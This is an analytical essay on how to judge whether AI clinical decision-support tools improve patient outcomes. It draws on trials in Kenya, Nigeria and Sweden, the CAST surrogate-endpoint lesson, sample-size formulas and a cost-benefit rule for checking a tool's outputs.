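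The last three rows come from the panel's ratings of 2,000 visits. These ratings were also blinded, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. If half of the diagnoses without the tool reached a given rating, an odds ratio of 1.74 would correspond to about 64 per cent reaching it with the tool. The ratio therefore does not mean that good diagnoses were 74 per cent more common.

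Graded quality clearly improved, but the evidence on treatment failure was inconclusive. The researchers also checked specific decisions, such as whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics and whether adults with high blood pressure were diagnosed and treated. None improved significantly, although some groups were small, with only 315 patients in the comparison of antibiotics for fever. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, more than the 4 cents that each use of the model cost. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the 4 cents exclude the other costs of running the tool.

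### Why the crude rates and the adjusted ratio disagree

Slightly more patients had a treatment failure with the tool than without it, which gives a crude odds ratio of 1.08. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77, which suggests about 23 per cent fewer failures with the tool. Agweyu and colleagues do not discuss this reversal, but a plausible reason is that the two groups came from different mixes of clinics.

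The researchers randomised officers, and this left the groups very uneven at some clinics. At Zimmerman, the largest, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics such as Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to AI, the tool would look worse than it was. A hypothetical example with two clinics shows how this can happen:

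| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

In this example, the tool reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool because most of the patients in the tool group attend the clinic where failures are common. This is known as Simpson's paradox. The trial's statistical model adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers. The adjusted ratio is therefore a better estimate of the tool's effect than the crude percentages, but the apparent benefit depends on the model.

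The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than 14 separate results would be, because the method used pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them. The trial also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. These losses are small for a trial of nearly 10,000, but they add to the doubt because each group had only about 100 failures.

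The interval of 0.55 to 1.08 is compatible with anything from a 45 per cent reduction in the odds of failure to an 8 per cent increase. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to 1 more. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial does not prove there was no benefit. It was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate, so a smaller effect could easily go undetected.

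Public accounts of the trial emphasised different parts of this result. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but did not mention that the crude rate was higher with the tool. The title of Pkhakadze's *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Shows No Benefit Over Standard Care* (2026) could lead readers to think the trial ruled out a benefit. The University of Birmingham's title mentions only the improvement in clinicians' decisions.

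### Good advice that clinicians often left unused

The trial's panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in another 424, a total of 91.8 per cent. It judged the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42 cases (4.2 per cent).

Officers fully followed the advice in 19.5 per cent of the 1,000 cases, partly followed it in 57.3 per cent and did not follow it in 23.2 per cent. The panel thought the officers' decision about whether to follow it was justified in only 28.4 per cent of cases. At most 195 of the 716 unjustified decisions were to follow the advice fully, so at least 521 were to follow it only partly or not at all. In the panel's view, the officers therefore under-relied on the tool much more often than they over-relied on it.

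The panel may have been too harsh, because a record often omits the reason for a decision. In the first study, one clinician complained of receiving red alerts for prescribing injections, even after writing down that the patient vomited everything he swallowed. Other clinicians asked for advice that accounted for which drugs were available locally. The review covered only red alerts, so it could not identify dangerous plans that the tool had marked green.

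### The Nigerian study

The Penda reviewers graded records of patients they had never met. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians who had examined the patients would reach the same conclusion. The study covered 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025.

Each patient first saw one of 21 community health workers, who wrote a care plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker revised it or left it unchanged. An on-site physician then examined the patient independently and provided the treatment. Later, usually that evening or the next day, the physician rated the health worker's plans from before and after the model's comments, without being told which was which. Before 25 February, a software error always showed physicians the unassisted plan first. The researchers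 therefore used only the 491 later visits for these ratings, and each comparison included 450 of those visits or slightly fewer.

In response to the model's advice, health workers changed the prescriptions in 54 per cent of plans, the diagnoses in 41 per cent and the tests in 33 per cent. After 95 per cent of visits, they said the model had helped them provide better care.

The on-site physicians saw little or no improvement. They found at least one error in 64.2 per cent of the unassisted plans, and this rate was only 0.9 points lower with the model's advice (95 per cent interval from about 4 points lower to 2 points higher). Missing medicines fell by 2.5 points from 38.3 per cent, and missing care instructions by 2.2 points from 41.1 per cent. Diagnoses did not improve, and useless tests rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. For about half of the patients, the physicians thought the two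 plans would do equal harm. For the rest, they preferred the assisted plan only slightly more often than the unassisted one.

Academic physicians who read the notes were much more favourable. Two of them rated the unassisted and revised plans for 59 patients, chosen because the on-site physician had thought the unassisted plan especially harmful or the revision especially important.

| Change with the model's advice, same 59 patients | Academic physicians, reading notes | On-site physicians, who had examined the patients |
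|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Plans that could cause short-term harm | −12.5 points | −5.0 points |
| Plans that could cause long-term harm | −8.4 points | −6.5 points |

All three improvements were statistically significant in the academic physicians' ratings, but none was in the on-site physicians' ratings. However, 59 patients are too few to measure the disagreement between the two groups precisely. The gap for plans with any error is about 12 points, with a rough interval from about zero to 25 if the two sets of ratings are treated as independent.

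Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model's advice changed their plans, and the academic physicians expected more benefit from this than the on-site physicians did. Either group could be right. The academic physicians had more training and may have judged long-term risk better, but the on-site physicians had spoken to the patients and may have had reason to doubt that more aggressive treatment would succeed.

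The researchers gave patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia, which provided a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion. The model's advice led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for urinary infection and anaemia, nearly all of which were negative. Only one of the 27 additional anaemia tests was positive. The advice did not significantly reduce the number of missed cases or the share of cases in which the treatment plan did not match the patient's condition.

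### How well the health workers chose among recommendations

The model recommended an average of 3.8 changes to the health worker's plan for each patient. To estimate how many were helpful, Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 compare each change with the on-site physician's plan. About 53 per cent would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35 per cent would have moved it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear.

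Health workers followed 37 per cent of the recommendations that would have brought their plans closer to the physician's and 34 per cent of those that would have moved them further away. These rates are similar to the adoption and resistance rates used in experiments. The health workers showed almost no ability to tell good advice from bad. They did better with general advice, such as advice on drinking fluids or when to return, following 34 per cent of recommendations that agreed with the physician and 11 per cent of those that did not. For laboratory tests, the figures were 48 and 45 per cent.

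Agreement with the physician is an imperfect measure of whether advice is good, since physicians also make mistakes, and these physicians missed nearly all the patients with anaemia. Still, this result is a warning for any hospital that expects its staff to filter out a tool's poor suggestions, because the health workers had been trained to treat the advice as possibly flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with.

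The Nigerian study can't show whether the advice would have improved anyone's health. Physicians treated every patient, and nobody carried out the health workers' plans, so no patient's care depended on the model. This protected patients, but it means the study compares two kinds of graded quality, alongside laboratory results.

### Image screening and other trials

Outcome data are easier to collect in image screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, as is standard. The AI estimated each woman's risk, and most low-risk mammograms then needed only one radiologist. In results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers (cancers found after a clear screening and before the next one) per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The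 ratio of these rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. This met the researchers' criterion that AI support be no worse than standard reading. AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by about 44 per cent.

Several features of screening make such a trial possible. The AI contributes to one decision, whether to call the woman back. A biopsy can establish whether she has cancer, and health systems routinely record cancers that appear later. Screening programmes also examine huge numbers of people in the same way, so a trial can include 100,000 without telephoning each one. Primary care patients, by contrast, might have anything from a rash to heart failure, and Agweyu and colleagues concede that no measure for a single disease would capture what a general tool does.

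The Swedish trial recorded only about 175 interval cancers, fewer than the 196 treatment failures in Kenya. But it reached a clearer conclusion, partly because showing that AI support is not much worse than two radiologists, while saving work, takes less evidence than showing that patients do better. Interval cancers are also only an intermediate outcome. What matters most to the women is whether fewer of them die or need harsh treatment.

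Trials in chronic disease can measure outcomes such as blood pressure in every patient instead of waiting for rare events. HealthDay's *Clinical Decision Support System Does Not Improve CKD Outcomes* (2026) reports on a trial of decision-support software for chronic kidney disease at 30 primary care centres, with 3,390 patients. HealthDay does not describe the software as AI, but the result is relevant because its purpose was similar. After six months, neither blood pressure nor long-term blood sugar had improved. Diagnosis rates rose by 21.4 percentage points at centres with the software, and without a comparison group, people would probably have credited the software. But rates rose by 27.9 points at centres without it, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Doctors in both groups had received training from kidney specialists, which may explain the rise.

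### Why better grades did not lead to measurably healthier patients

The simplest explanation for the Kenyan result is that the trial had too few treatment failures to detect a realistic benefit. In the first Penda study, clinicians without the tool made a treatment error in about 57 per cent of visits. In the trial, only about 2 per cent of patients had a treatment failure. Most errors, as the physicians graded them, therefore did not lead to a recorded failure within two weeks. If every failure resulted from a treatment error, and all treatment errors were equally likely to cause one, a tool that prevented 13 per cent of errors would also prevent 13 per cent of failures, reducing them from 20 to between 17 and 18 per 1,000 patients. The trial's interval includes both this reduction and no effect.

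The two Penda findings are compatible, because better grades could have led to an improvement in health too small for the trial to detect. The true benefit would be smaller than 13 per cent if many failures had other causes, and larger if the tool mainly prevented the most dangerous errors.

A shortage of events can't explain why the Nigerian study found no improvement. The on-site physicians found errors in nearly two thirds of plans, so there was ample room for improvement, and the researchers compared two plans for the same patient. The kidney trial also found no improvement, although blood pressure could be measured in every patient.

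**Self-limiting illness.** Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. About 60 per cent of the patients in the Kenyan trial had a fever or an infection, and a patient with a cold will usually be well in two weeks even after an unnecessary antibiotic. This probably explains much of the difference between the error rate and the failure rate. Two weeks may also be too short to see some of the benefits. Michigan Public reports that a clinical officer at Penda thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. The tool drew her attention to his fast heart rate, she listened to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. If she had sent him home, he might have recovered from his cold and been counted as a success with the defect undetected.

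Reviewers who see only the record may give a clinician a higher grade for writing down more, even if the clinician examines patients the same way as before. The longer notes in the first Penda study, the lack of improvement in specific prescribing decisions in the trial, and the gap between academic and on-site physicians in Nigeria are consistent with this. But fuller notes are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The physicians who read the records in the first Penda study found that clinicians with the tool prescribed the wrong medicine less often, and the lower spending on antibiotics in the trial suggests that some prescriptions changed.

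A model can't give good advice about a symptom that nobody wrote down. To test whether missing information explained the model's bad advice, Abaluck and colleagues gave it the on-site physician's description of the patient along with the health worker's original plan. Its recommendations about laboratory tests came somewhat closer to the physician's decisions, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from those decisions. Missing information therefore seems to be a small part of the problem, unless the physicians' own notes were also incomplete.

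In the Kenyan trial, officers fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts, and the researchers did nothing extra to encourage them. More coaching might have produced a larger effect, as it may have done in the first study. In Nigeria, following more of the advice would probably have helped little, because nearly half of the recommendations would not have brought the plan closer to the physician's. The Kenyan tool did not necessarily give better advice, because the Kenyan panel judged it from records, as the academic physicians in Nigeria did, and physicians who had examined the patients might have rated it lower.

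When researchers respond to poor uptake by analysing only the patients for whom clinicians used the tool, the comparison is no longer randomised (StatsChat, 2026). A trial of an AI stethoscope did this as an additional analysis, and detection of heart failure was 2.33 times as high in the AI group. Doctors may have chosen to use the device on patients they already suspected of having heart disease, and statistical adjustment can correct for this only if the researchers recorded the relevant differences. Detecting more disease also does not necessarily improve patients' health.

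Features of the Kenyan trial may also have hidden part of a real effect. Officers with and without the tool worked in the same clinics and could learn from each other. One clinician in the first study had noticed that colleagues without the tool were writing better notes too. Unless the researchers kept the groups from the first study, some officers in the comparison group had probably used the tool until a few days before the trial. If they had learned to avoid common mistakes, as the falling number of initial red alerts suggests, they would have continued to do so without it. Penda's standards were also already high, because automatic reminders and other improvements had raised adherence to guidelines from 40 to over 90 per cent. Clinics with weaker care might benefit more, but they might also lack the staff and software that Penda used to make the tool work.

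## How to test whether a signal predicts patient outcomes

A surrogate is a measure used in place of a patient outcome because it is quicker or easier to obtain. Anyone who treats a rise in graded quality as evidence that patients will do better is using graded quality as a surrogate. Drug researchers have long used surrogates, such as blood pressure for strokes and tumour size for survival, and they learned how to test them from some serious mistakes.

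Developers of medical AI seldom test whether a signal predicts patient outcomes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) reviewed 56 medical benchmarks for language models and found that 45 per cent did not address whether scores correlate with performance in clinical practice. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) reports that 702 of 789 evaluations based their correct answers on guidelines or human opinion.

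### A surrogate that improved while more patients died

Patients who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die. In the 1980s, many doctors gave these patients drugs that suppress the extra beats, expecting this to save lives. Hundreds of thousands of patients a year received them, according to *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020).

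The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) randomly assigned 1,498 patients to a placebo or to one of two antiarrhythmic drugs, encainide and flecainide. It included only patients whose extra heartbeats a drug had already suppressed, so treatment had already succeeded on the surrogate measure. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent), as Journal Watch reported. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, but such deaths were 3.6 times as likely among patients taking them, according to the review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*.

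DeMets and colleagues describe three reasons why a surrogate can mislead. Each could also apply to the grades that physicians give to care plans:

- The surrogate may play no part in how the disease harms patients. For example, a fuller note may earn a higher grade without affecting anyone's health.
- The treatment may work in ways the surrogate does not measure. A tool might prompt a clinician to see a sick child again the next day, which helps the child even if the graded plan looks the same.
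- The treatment may have unintended effects, as the heart drugs did. A tool that improves one patient's plan might take up time that the next patient needed.

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition. As *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for surrogates, explains, he considered a surrogate valid if testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Researchers usually check this with four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, sets out. For an AI tool and graded quality, they would be:

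1. The tool improves the patient outcome.
2. The tool improves graded quality.
3. Graded quality correlates with the outcome.
4. Among patients whose care has the same grade, the outcome no longer depends on whether the clinician had the tool.

The fourth condition is the most demanding. If $T$ is the outcome, $S$ the surrogate and $Z$ the treatment group, it requires

$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

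Suppose 10,000 patients see clinicians without a tool and 10,000 see clinicians with it, and physicians grade each treatment plan as good or poor. The tool raises the share of good plans from 50 to 65 per cent. This could happen because care improves or because clinicians only write better notes:

| | Without the tool | With the tool, if care improves | With the tool, if only notes improve |
|---|---|---|---|
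| Failures among good plans | 50 of 5,000 (1.0%) | 65 of 6,500 (1.0%) | 95 of 6,500 (1.5%) |
| Failures among poor plans | 150 of 5,000 (3.0%) | 105 of 3,500 (3.0%) | 105 of 3,500 (3.0%) |
| All treatment failures | 200 (2.0%) | 170 (1.7%) | 200 (2.0%) |

If care improves, a good plan carries a 1 per cent risk of failure with or without the tool. The fourth condition holds, and the better grades account for the whole fall in failures. If only the notes improve, 1,500 patients have better-written plans but receive the same care as before. Their risk stays at 3 per cent, which raises the failure rate among "good" plans to 1.5 per cent and violates the condition.

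Prentice's criteria are hard to apply in practice. The Kenyan trial found no significant effect on treatment failure, so it does not meet the first condition and can't show whether the grades are a valid surrogate. A single trial is usually too small to check the fourth condition, according to *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's standard very high and probably unrealistic.

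A signal can also pass the statistical test without causing the outcome, because the two may have a common cause (*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* discusses this problem). For example, experienced clinicians may write better plans and also notice sooner when a patient is deteriorating. Randomising who gets the tool doesn't remove this problem, because it doesn't randomise who gets a good grade.

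### Correlation across patients and across trials

Even when the tool improves only the notes, patients with good plans do better than patients with poor ones (1.5 versus 3.0 per cent failures). A hospital that checked only this correlation would think the grade was a good signal, although the tool had helped nobody. To rely on a surrogate, researchers also need to know that treatments which improve it more improve the outcome more. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, call the first correlation individual-level association and the second trial-level association.

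Cancer patients whose tumours shrink live longer than those whose tumours don't. But DeMets and colleagues describe an analysis of 24 trials of drugs that help the immune system attack cancer, in which the correlation between a drug's effect on tumour response and its effect on survival was only 0.57 (95 per cent interval 0.23 to 0.89). Manyara and colleagues cite a review of cancer surrogates (measures used in place of outcomes such as survival) in which 52 per cent had a correlation of this kind of 0.7 or less. Blood pressure is a much better surrogate. In an analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, larger reductions in blood pressure went with proportionally larger reductions in strokes, heart failure and deaths.

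An AI model can accurately predict which patients will die, as the number of extra heartbeats did, without being a valid surrogate. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) warns that good predictors and valid surrogates have different properties.

To measure trial-level association for AI advice, researchers would need several randomised trials with the same signal and the same outcome. They would plot each trial as a point, with the gain in the signal on one axis and the reduction in treatment failures on the other, then fit a line and calculate the uncertainty in its prediction for a new trial. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest gain in the signal for which the line predicts a benefit with reasonable certainty. If the signal were the percentage of good plans and the threshold were 12 percentage points, a hospital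 might accept a new version without an outcome trial if it gained 15 points, but not if it gained 8.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies this trial-level approach to language-model systems that developers test before release. For clinical advice, the graph has one imprecise point, from the Kenyan trial, and one point can't show whether larger gains in grades bring larger gains in health.

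A line based on old trials may also not hold for new tools. DeMets and colleagues stress that a surrogate validated for one class of drugs may fail for another, because the drugs may have different unintended effects. Similarly, trials of a tool that checks a clinician's plan may reveal little about one that writes the plan. A surrogate's failure may not generalize either. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the CAST results to patients with quite different heart conditions.

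### From a better score to a better outcome

A higher score can improve a patient's health only if it reflects better advice, the advice changes the clinician's decision, the decision changes the care the patient receives, and that care changes the outcome. Researchers can test each link separately. Suppose a new version of a tool scores higher than the old one:

| Link | How to test it | Patients affected per 1,000 (hypothetical) |
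|---|---|---|
| Better score to better advice | Physicians examine the patient and judge both versions' advice without knowing which is which | 60 more receive correct advice about a serious error |
| Better advice to changed decision | Compare the clinician's plan before and after the advice, or between randomised groups | 30 |
| Changed decision to changed care | Check pharmacy, laboratory and referral records, and ask patients what they took | 24 |
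| Changed care to changed outcome | Follow up patients in a randomised trial | 2 |

In this example, clinicians act on half of the additional correct advice, which affects 30 patients. Six of them never get the new treatment, perhaps because the pharmacy has run out or they can't afford it. The treatment prevents a failure in one of every 12 patients who receive it, or two of the remaining 24. If 20 patients in 1,000 would otherwise have a treatment failure, the better version reduces the rate from 2.0 to 1.8 per cent. A version that gives better advice to 6 per cent of patients may therefore have a very small effect on outcomes.

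The calculation assumes that clinicians are as likely to follow important advice as minor advice. If they mostly accept minor suggestions, the benefit will be smaller than calculated.

Measuring each step between a tool's advice and patient outcomes helps explain why the tool did not improve those outcomes. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* describes a system that shortened the time to treatment for heart attacks, but the rate of deaths, further heart attacks and admissions for heart failure over the next year did not significantly improve. The system changed care, but the study could not show that this changed outcomes. Another study in the same review did report fewer deaths.

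Most research covers only part of the path to patient outcomes. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* reviewed 10 studies and found that they generally assessed different tools and patients at different stages, so the results could not be linked. Only two were trials that measured outcomes important to patients, and neither found a benefit. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* recommends that researchers state in advance how they expect a tool to help patients, then measure that mechanism directly.

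### How many patients an outcome trial needs

When each patient either has the outcome or does not, a trial needs approximately this many patients in each arm:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which is called its power. Detecting a fall from 2.0 to 1.8 per cent requires 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0177)/0.002², or about 73,000 patients per arm. That is 146,000 in total, about 15 times as many as in the Kenyan trial.

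Agweyu and colleagues had planned for a fall from 2 to 1 per cent, which needs only about 2,300 patients per arm by the same formula. They allowed for clustering and loss to follow-up, and set a total target of 9,000. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a benefit one fifth as large requires at least 25 times as many patients.

Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, said in an NPR story that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. This is close to 146,000, but he did not say how large a difference he meant. Without clustering, a trial of 139,000 people could detect a fall from 2.0 to about 1.8 per cent. With the allowance for clustering that Agweyu and colleagues used, the rate would have to fall to about 1.75 per cent.

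Clustering increases the required sample size because patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient provides less new information. Researchers multiply the sample size by the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of patients per clinician and $\rho$ measures how similar their outcomes are. The Kenyan researchers assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per officer, which implies that $\rho$ is about 0.0056. This raises the required sample in each arm from 73,000 patients to about 110,000, seen by more than 1,200 officers.

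With this value of $\rho$, 50 officers per arm can never provide as much information as 9,000 independent patients, however many patients they see, so following the original officers for several more years would not be enough. A larger trial needs many more clinicians, who may be harder to recruit than patients.

Commoner outcomes require far fewer patients:

| Failure rate without the tool | Patients per arm to detect a 10% relative reduction | Patients per arm to detect a 20% relative reduction |
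|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73,000 | 17,300 |
| 5% | 28,400 | 6,700 |
| 10% | 13,500 | 3,200 |
| 20% | 6,000 | 1,400 |
| 40% | 2,300 | 560 |

These figures also do not account for clustering. Enrolling only higher-risk patients, such as infants with a fever, would raise the failure rate. If one patient in ten has a 10 per cent risk, researchers would have to screen 270,000 visits to enrol 27,000 such patients, although staff would only need to follow up those enrolled. Researchers would also learn little about low-risk patients, who have less to gain from the tool but could still be harmed by unnecessary tests.

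Researchers can instead choose a more common outcome, such as still having symptoms after three days, or combine several outcomes. The medical news service epocrates suggests that future trials may need combined outcomes or measures of care. But if a trial combines deaths with minor complaints, the complaints will largely determine the result, so Manyara and colleagues encourage researchers to report each component separately.

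A trial can need even fewer patients if its outcome is measured on a scale. If blood pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, a trial needs about 390 patients per arm to detect an average difference of 3 mmHg, before allowing for clustering.

### Why routine records can mislead

Hospitals already have millions of records, so it is tempting to compare patients whose clinicians followed the tool with patients whose clinicians overrode it. The comparison can be badly wrong because clinicians are more likely to override advice about sicker patients. In this hypothetical example, overriding the tool has no effect on anyone:

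| Treatment failures | Clinician followed the tool | Clinician overrode the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 9 of 900 (1%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Severe illness | 60 of 600 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All patients | 69 of 1,500 (4.6%) | 41 of 500 (8.2%) |

Overrides appear to nearly double the failure rate. Analysts can correct this estimate if the record shows how ill each patient was, but clinicians often override a tool because of something they saw and did not write down.

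Patient records contain outcomes only for the care that patients received, so they cannot show whether a recommendation that clinicians overrode would have worked better. Similarly, if clinicians test mainly the patients whom a tool flags, the cases it misses will often go unrecorded, and the tool will seem more sensitive than it is.

Advice can also change the outcome used to judge it. Suppose a tool correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 30 per cent risk of dying without treatment. Their doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk, and 15 die instead of 30. The tool's estimates now look too high because doctors acted on them. If the developer recalibrates the tool on these records, it will report a 15 per cent risk for similar patients, and doctors may stop giving them the treatment that lowered the risk.

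Finally, developers often replace a model before researchers have finished studying it. The Kenyan trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and appeared in a journal in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for a particular time, since newer models are likely to perform better. This is a good reason to validate signals as well as products, because researchers can learn little about a new model from a trial of its predecessor, but a signal that had predicted outcomes across several models would give them some basis for judging it.

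### Choosing a study design

The feasible designs differ greatly in cost, and the cheaper ones test only the early links:

| Design | Main cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Independent examination of the same patient | A second clinician's time for a few hundred patients | Whether advice brings plans closer to those of someone who saw the patient |
| Laboratory confirmation | Tests for every patient with relevant symptoms | Whether diagnoses are right, for diseases with a good test |
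| Randomising clinicians | Follow-up of thousands of patients, or over 100,000 for small benefits | The tool's effect on care and outcomes |
| Randomising clinics | The same follow-up, with many more clinics | The same effect, with less mixing between groups |
| Stepped introduction | Mainly data collection, if the hospital is introducing the tool anyway | The effect on outcomes, if the analysis can separate it from other changes over time |
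| Randomising whether a signal is displayed | A small software change, plus any follow-up | Whether seeing the signal changes decisions or outcomes |
| Pooling trials | Many trials with the same measures | Whether gains in the signal predict gains in outcomes |

Independent examination is a sensible place to start. If each examination takes 20 minutes, 450 patients require 150 hours of a physician's time. The Nigerian researchers combined these examinations with laboratory tests, so they did not have to wait for rare events. However, neither method shows whether patients end up healthier.

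Agweyu and colleagues randomised officers instead of individual patients because an officer who used the tool for one patient could apply what she had learned to the next. Even so, 306 patients saw officers from both groups, and a configuration error briefly gave some comparison-group officers access to the tool. Randomising whole clinics would have prevented much of this mixing, but with only 16 clinics, a few unusual ones could have determined the result.

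In a stepped introduction, every clinic eventually gets the tool, and researchers randomise the order. This suits a hospital group that has already decided to buy it. For example, 24 clinics might start in six groups of four, two months apart. Researchers then compare results from the same months at clinics that have the tool and clinics still waiting for it, because in a before-and-after comparison the end of the flu season could look like a benefit of the tool. If the developer updates the model halfway through, the later clinics will be testing a different product.

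Software can randomise whether a signal is displayed for each patient, so the same clinician sees it for some patients and not for others. This design can show whether displaying a confidence figure is useful, but not whether a tool with a higher score makes patients healthier. To test that, researchers could randomise clinics to an old version of the tool or a higher-scoring new one. If developers did this for each major release and measured the same outcomes every time, they would gradually build up enough trials to pool. Manyara and colleagues recommend that researchers whose trials rely on a surrogate consider also collecting the patient outcome, even as a secondary outcome, because later analyses can use it.

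*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) recommends evaluating systems in stages, like the phases of drug trials. This would save a lot of money. If physicians who examine the patients find the advice from a new version of a system no better than the old version's, there is little reason to enrol 146,000 people to measure its effect on health.

### When measuring care is enough

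Some tools do not need an outcome trial. If a doctor orders ten times the correct dose of a blood thinner and a tool catches the mistake, nobody has to randomise patients to learn that the correct dose is safer. Requiring such a trial would delay a useful tool and expose the comparison group to a known danger. The same argument applies to warnings about a recorded drug allergy. In these cases, it is enough to show that clinicians make fewer errors, provided that:

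- good evidence already links the change in care to better outcomes
- the patients resemble those in that evidence
- researchers measure the care patients received, not only what the note says
- the tool does not cause comparable harm in other ways, such as by generating so many false alarms that clinicians ignore the real ones

Control of high blood pressure could also qualify. The evidence linking blood pressure to outcomes comes mainly from drug trials, and Manyara and colleagues caution that the link may not hold for a procedure that lowers blood pressure by a different route. But the usual drugs work the same way when a tool leads doctors to prescribe them. If patients similar to those in the trials take the drugs and their blood pressure falls, there is good reason to expect fewer strokes.

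The argument is much weaker for a general assistant that comments on everything from coughs to chest pain. Its overall grade combines scores for advice with proven benefit, advice with uncertain benefit, and documentation. Agweyu and colleagues say that better care processes may eventually improve outcomes, which is a reasonable hypothesis. A developer could make a stronger case by separately reporting how often the tool corrects errors known to harm patients.

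A widely accepted link between a signal and patient outcomes can be wrong. Before the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), many doctors considered it good practice to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack, but the trial found that the drugs it tested for this purpose increased deaths. A rubric written by cardiologists before the trial might have given points for prescribing those drugs, and the AI tool with the highest score could have been the one whose advice led to the most deaths.

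## Granting, watching and withdrawing reliance

Trials large enough to show that a tool improves patients' health will be rare, so hospitals have to use weaker evidence to decide which outputs clinicians may act on without a full check. The decision depends on how often the tool is wrong, how likely a check is to reveal an error, and how much harm the error would do.

### When a check is worth its cost

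Checking an output pays when

$$e\,d\,H > C$$

where *e* and *d* are again the tool's error rate and the chance of catching an error, *H* is the average harm an uncaught error does, and *C* is the cost of checking. *H* and *C* have to be in the same unit. Dollars are convenient, although people can reasonably disagree about the price of an injury.

Checking an AI-drafted message that tells a patient how often to apply a moisturiser can cost more than it saves. If 5 per cent of such drafts contain an error, a clinician catches 60 per cent of those errors, and a typical error costs $20 because someone has to phone the patient, each check saves 0.05 × 0.6 × $20, or $0.60, on average. A two-minute check by a clinician whose time is worth $2 a minute costs $4.

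Checking the tool's advice is worth the cost when it concerns the dose of a blood thinner for a patient with failing kidneys. Suppose an error does $50,000 of harm on average, and a ten-minute check costs $20 and catches 80 per cent of errors. Even if the tool is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, each check prevents an average of $400 of harm.

Rearranging the formula gives a break-even error rate of *C*/(*dH*), below which checking is not worthwhile. This rate is 33 per cent for the moisturiser and 0.05 per cent, or 1 in 2,000, for the blood thinner. Evidence that a tool is right 95 per cent of the time is therefore more than enough to justify skipping the check for the moisturiser, but far too weak to justify skipping it for the blood thinner.

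A hospital can also ask for a quicker check. Looking up the patient's kidney function might take 30 seconds and catch most of the dangerous dosing errors. The formula leaves out the harm clinicians do when they replace correct advice with something worse, and this harm makes checking less worthwhile. It also leaves out what the hospital learns from checks. If clinicians stopped checking, nobody would notice a rise in the error rate, so some random checks are worth keeping even when the formula doesn't justify them.

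### What a clean record proves

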